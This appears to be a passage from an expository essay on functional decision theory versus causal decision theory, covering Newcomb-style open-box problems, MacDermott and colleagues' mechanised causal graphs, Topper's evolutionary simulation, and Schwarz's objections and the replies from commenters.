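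A commenter on Schwarz's review of the theory gave a more vivid version of the problem, without the million. In Schwarz's tidied version, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she paid $20 only because she had worked out that he would return the $9 under functional decision theory, and that otherwise she would have paid $10. Returning the money leaves Fred with $11, which under the theory he compares with $10, so he returns it. The commenter asked whether Fred is supposed to hallucinate a smaller sum in his wallet while he thinks about refusing. If Alice forecasts correctly with probability *p*, and asks for nothing back from a $10 payment, the theory recommends returning the $9 only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%, but it then does so even though Fred can see that he has the full $20.

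### Two departures from causal decision theory

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate the parts of the theory using a mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has one variable each for the prediction, the act and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a second variable for each, which fixes how the first responds to its causes. For the act, this second variable is the agent's decision rule, which here is the same as its policy. In the open-box problem, the rule influences the prediction, the prediction determines what the agent sees, and the rule and what the agent sees together determine the act.

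Write *D* for the act, *R* for the rule, *x* for the observation and *U* for the payoff. The theories then maximise different quantities:

- **Evidential:** E(*U* | *D*, *x*)
- **Causal:** E(*U* | do(*D*), *x*)
- **Functional:** E(*U* | do(*R*)), in a graph that includes logical dependence

Unlike causal decision theory, functional decision theory doesn't update on *x*, and it treats the logical consequences of a rule as effects of that rule. MacDermott and colleagues make these two changes separately and get six theories. The last column of their results is for a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical source code.

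| Theory | Closed box | Open box | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Causal | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Functional, with updating | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Evidential, without updating | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Causal, without updating | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Functional | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

The results in the open-box column depend only on whether a theory updates. The agent has its rule before the predictor makes the forecast, so the forecast is a physical effect of the rule, and a causal theory that chooses rules without updating leaves the $1,000 behind. Logical dependence matters in the twin problem because neither player's rule physically causes the other's. The third row, which is not timeless decision theory, holds the observation fixed while varying the act, so the box stays full.

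The graphs also give a general reason to prefer the full-box rule. MacDermott and colleagues recommend that predictions depend on an agent's decision rule and never on its act. No graph of this kind can represent the circular actual-act rule.

One could, in principle, learn what the updateless causal theory needs to know by randomly assigning rules to agents before the predictor studies them, then recording what the agents earn. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet describe a corresponding experiment for logical dependence. The updateless causal theory doesn't need logical dependence in the open-box problem, but functional decision theory needs it to answer an objection from two-boxers. A two-boxer would accept every result of the experiment and reply that someone already looking at the million can't change the rule the predictor studied. Functional decision theory answers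 that the agent is settling now what its function returns, and that the forecast depends on that output.

### Supposing the impossible

If the function returns "one-box" for the input "full", it does so by logical necessity. It could no more return "two-box" for that input than 6,288 + 1,048 could equal 3,159. An agent that evaluates two-boxing is therefore supposing something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formula doesn't supply one, because it takes the graph *G* as given. They say that working out such graphs from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem for the theory. The agent can't simply deduce what would follow from two-boxing, because of the problem of spurious proofs.

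Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The agent also needs to work out only how a prediction would change. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent may already have worked out that it will one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares' other example, how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false, is closer to the agent's situation because the theorem has been proven. It is much harder to say what a correct answer to that question would look like.

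*On Functional Decision Theory* raises three worries about supposing that the decision function returns an output other than its actual one. The first is that the agent could draw absurd conclusions if it reasoned as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction, where they suppose a falsehood and accept whatever follows. It could conclude that the large box would be empty, that it would hold a million, or that it would hold a round square. The second is that the agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. Its probabilities are then incoherent, and Schwarz doubts that a standard theorem about rational preference, which Yudkowsky and Soares claim for their theory, still applies to the agent. The third is that if the function returned something else for this problem, it might also return something else for other problems. The theory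 could then recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer critics partly by arguing that causal decision theorists also imagine impossibilities, since a deterministic agent can perform only one act. Schwarz replies that when we imagine a two-boxer taking one box, we imagine a possible scenario in which her decision function returns "one-box". His reply works as long as the predictor can make mistakes. But if the predictor is perfect and the million is visible, the causal theorist also has to drop part of the problem's description to imagine two-boxing.

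### How similar must a substitute be?

An agent could try to avoid the impossible supposition by asking "What if I used a different decision function?" Yudkowsky and Soares reject this approach because the predictor studied the function the agent actually has. For the prediction to change, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

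Leong's version avoids the objection because he replaces the function everywhere it occurs. In his imagined world, the predictor studies the substitute and predicts its output correctly, so nothing impossible happens. Schwarz similarly asks why the agent in this problem doesn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Such agents exist, even if they don't follow functional decision theory.

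Leong leaves open how similar the substitute must be to the original. The two-boxer and the rebel both take both boxes when they see that the large one is full, but with a perfect predictor the two-boxer earns $1,000 and the rebel earns nothing, so specifying that choice alone isn't enough. The substitute should presumably also agree with the original on every other input, which excludes the rebel if the original takes both boxes on finding the large one empty.

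With a perfect predictor, this condition may be enough, because any program that meets it finds the large box empty and earns $1,000. With a fallible predictor, the result can also depend on how we write the substitute. Suppose we add the single exception "if the box is full, take both" to the original code. A predictor who reads every line will notice the exception, but one who judges agents by their general character may miss it and fill the box, and the substitute then earns $1,001,000. If we instead replace the original with a consistently greedy agent, the predictor will probably notice, but this agent may differ from the original in many other decisions.

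So the substitute must also be as easy to predict as the original. To check that, we need to know which features of an agent the predictor responds to. Leong's proposal replaces an impossible world with a possible one, but choosing the right possible world requires much the same information that Yudkowsky and Soares need for their graph.

### Agents that reproduce

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) wanted to settle the open-box problem "empirically" rather than philosophically. The simulation began with 3,000 agents, half using causal decision theory and half using functional decision theory. In each generation, every agent faced a 99% accurate predictor 100 times, with 10,000 points at stake in the large box and 1,000 in the small one. The predictor followed the full-box rule. After each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, favouring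 high scorers; removed 1%, favouring low scorers; and gave 0.1% a random type.

On these figures, a functional agent averages 9,910 points a round and a causal agent averages 1,100. Functional agents quickly took over the population. Even when every agent started as a causal one, functional agents had taken over 200 generations later.

Topper then drew the payoffs at random between 1 and 1,000,000, keeping the larger one for the large box, and drew the predictor's accuracy at random between 50% and 100%. Functional agents dominated three of the six runs after 500 generations. The lowest accuracy in those three was 68.9%. Write *H* for the contents of a full large box and *L* for the small one. A functional agent leaves *L* behind only if

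(2*p* − 1) × *H* > *p* × *L*.

Otherwise it takes both boxes, and neither type has an advantage. If the payoffs are independent draws, the condition holds about 61% of the time, so three wins out of six is unsurprising.

The simulation confirms the expected values, which nobody disputed. Topper's program selects agents by their average score over all rounds, including the many in which causal agents find an empty box, and this is the one-boxer's standard of success. If the program counted only the rounds with a full box, causal agents would score 1,000 points more than functional agents every time. The result also doesn't favour functional decision theory in particular, because an agent with no theory, built to leave the small box alone whenever the large one is full, would reproduce just as fast.

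Topper hopes that such a model can dissolve some questions about what it means to be rational by showing that a willingness to give up money can spread. The model does show this for a world with these predictors. Topper thinks our world is somewhat like that one, since people can partly read each other's intentions and treat those who seem trustworthy better.

Schwarz has another explanation for such behaviour. Evolution could produce causal decision theorists who care about other people, or who are too proud to give in to a threat. These motives, rather than a new theory of choice, would lead them to cooperate with a twin and refuse to pay a blackmailer. They would still take both open boxes, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

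### Schwarz and the theory's defenders

Schwarz wrote his review after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. His main objection to the theory itself is that its recommendations in cases like the open boxes are "insane". In his example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, once, and can almost always predict who will pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so "not being blackmailed" isn't among your options. He grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

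A commenter called James answered in 2022 that the theory does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Someone disposed to pay always loses $1. If we value ruin at $1,000,000, someone disposed to refuse loses that much whenever the blackmailer wrongly expects payment, so refusing is better only if that happens less than once in a million times. Schwarz's example therefore needs an extraordinary predictor. He had stipulated a highly reliable one, and he asked James whether he disagreed that such a case was possible. The open-box problem needs far less accuracy, because the functional agent gives up $1,000 to win $1,000,000.

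*On Functional Decision Theory* also disputes that functional agents do better. If a functional agent and a causal agent each face a full box, the causal agent leaves with $1,000 more. Schwarz says the causal agent also gets $1,000 more when the box is empty, but under the full-box rule the two agents tie there because both take the $1,000. Another commenter objected in 2019 that these comparisons are impossible if the predictor is perfect and improbable if it isn't, because causal agents hardly ever see a full box. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. He would test a theory on a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", though he admitted that he couldn't prove this was the better test. His opponents reject this test because it gives the full box the same weight whether an agent usually sees one or almost never does.

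Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no precise definition of fairness. They describe a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of a functional agent. A functional agent always loses this game, while a causal agent may win. The game seems unfair even though its outcome depends only on what the players do.

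James proposed treating thought experiments like software tests, writing each one as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing. Anyone who writes a program that scores whole strategies has already adopted the updateless standard, and a two-boxer would instead write one that starts with the box full.

Schwarz also objects that functional decision theory sometimes evaluates an act by looking at situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. In the open-box problem, when the agent considers taking both boxes with the million in view, the theory gives 99% of the weight to situations where the large box is empty, and the agent can't perform that act there. These situations can't be what would happen if the agent performed the act, because it is trivially true that if the agent did something, it would do it.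 Schwarz recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares stop describing their theory in terms of what would happen if the agent performed an act, and say that the agent supposes only that functional decision theory returns a certain output.

He thinks this supposition has strange results of its own. In his example, Procreation, a man would be miserable if he had children, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might never have been born. The theory therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist would.

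James replied that the father can't have faced the same choice, since the father's existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz pointed out that he had said only that the man has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. Another commenter objected that the comparison is unfair, because a causal agent can choose a good life without children, while the functional agent's alternative is never to have lived. That is how the functional agent sees his options, but he already exists, just as the agent in front of the full box can already take the million.

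Schwarz became less sure of causal decision theory when a commenter asked about autopilots. In the version he arrived at, three pilots with the same information control a plane by majority vote, and there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them. It seems obvious that all three should vote to fly on. But if the other two agree, a pilot's vote changes nothing, and if they disagree, something has probably gone wrong and it is safer to land. Causal decision theory therefore seems to tell each pilot to vote for landing, so the plane never reaches its destination. Schwarz called this "perplexing" and noted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up. He didn't think functional decision theory would help the autopilots the commenter had asked about. They have to respond to their instruments many times a second, and he shared the commenter's worry that a system would fly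 badly if it evaluated each command by imagining a different past and present.
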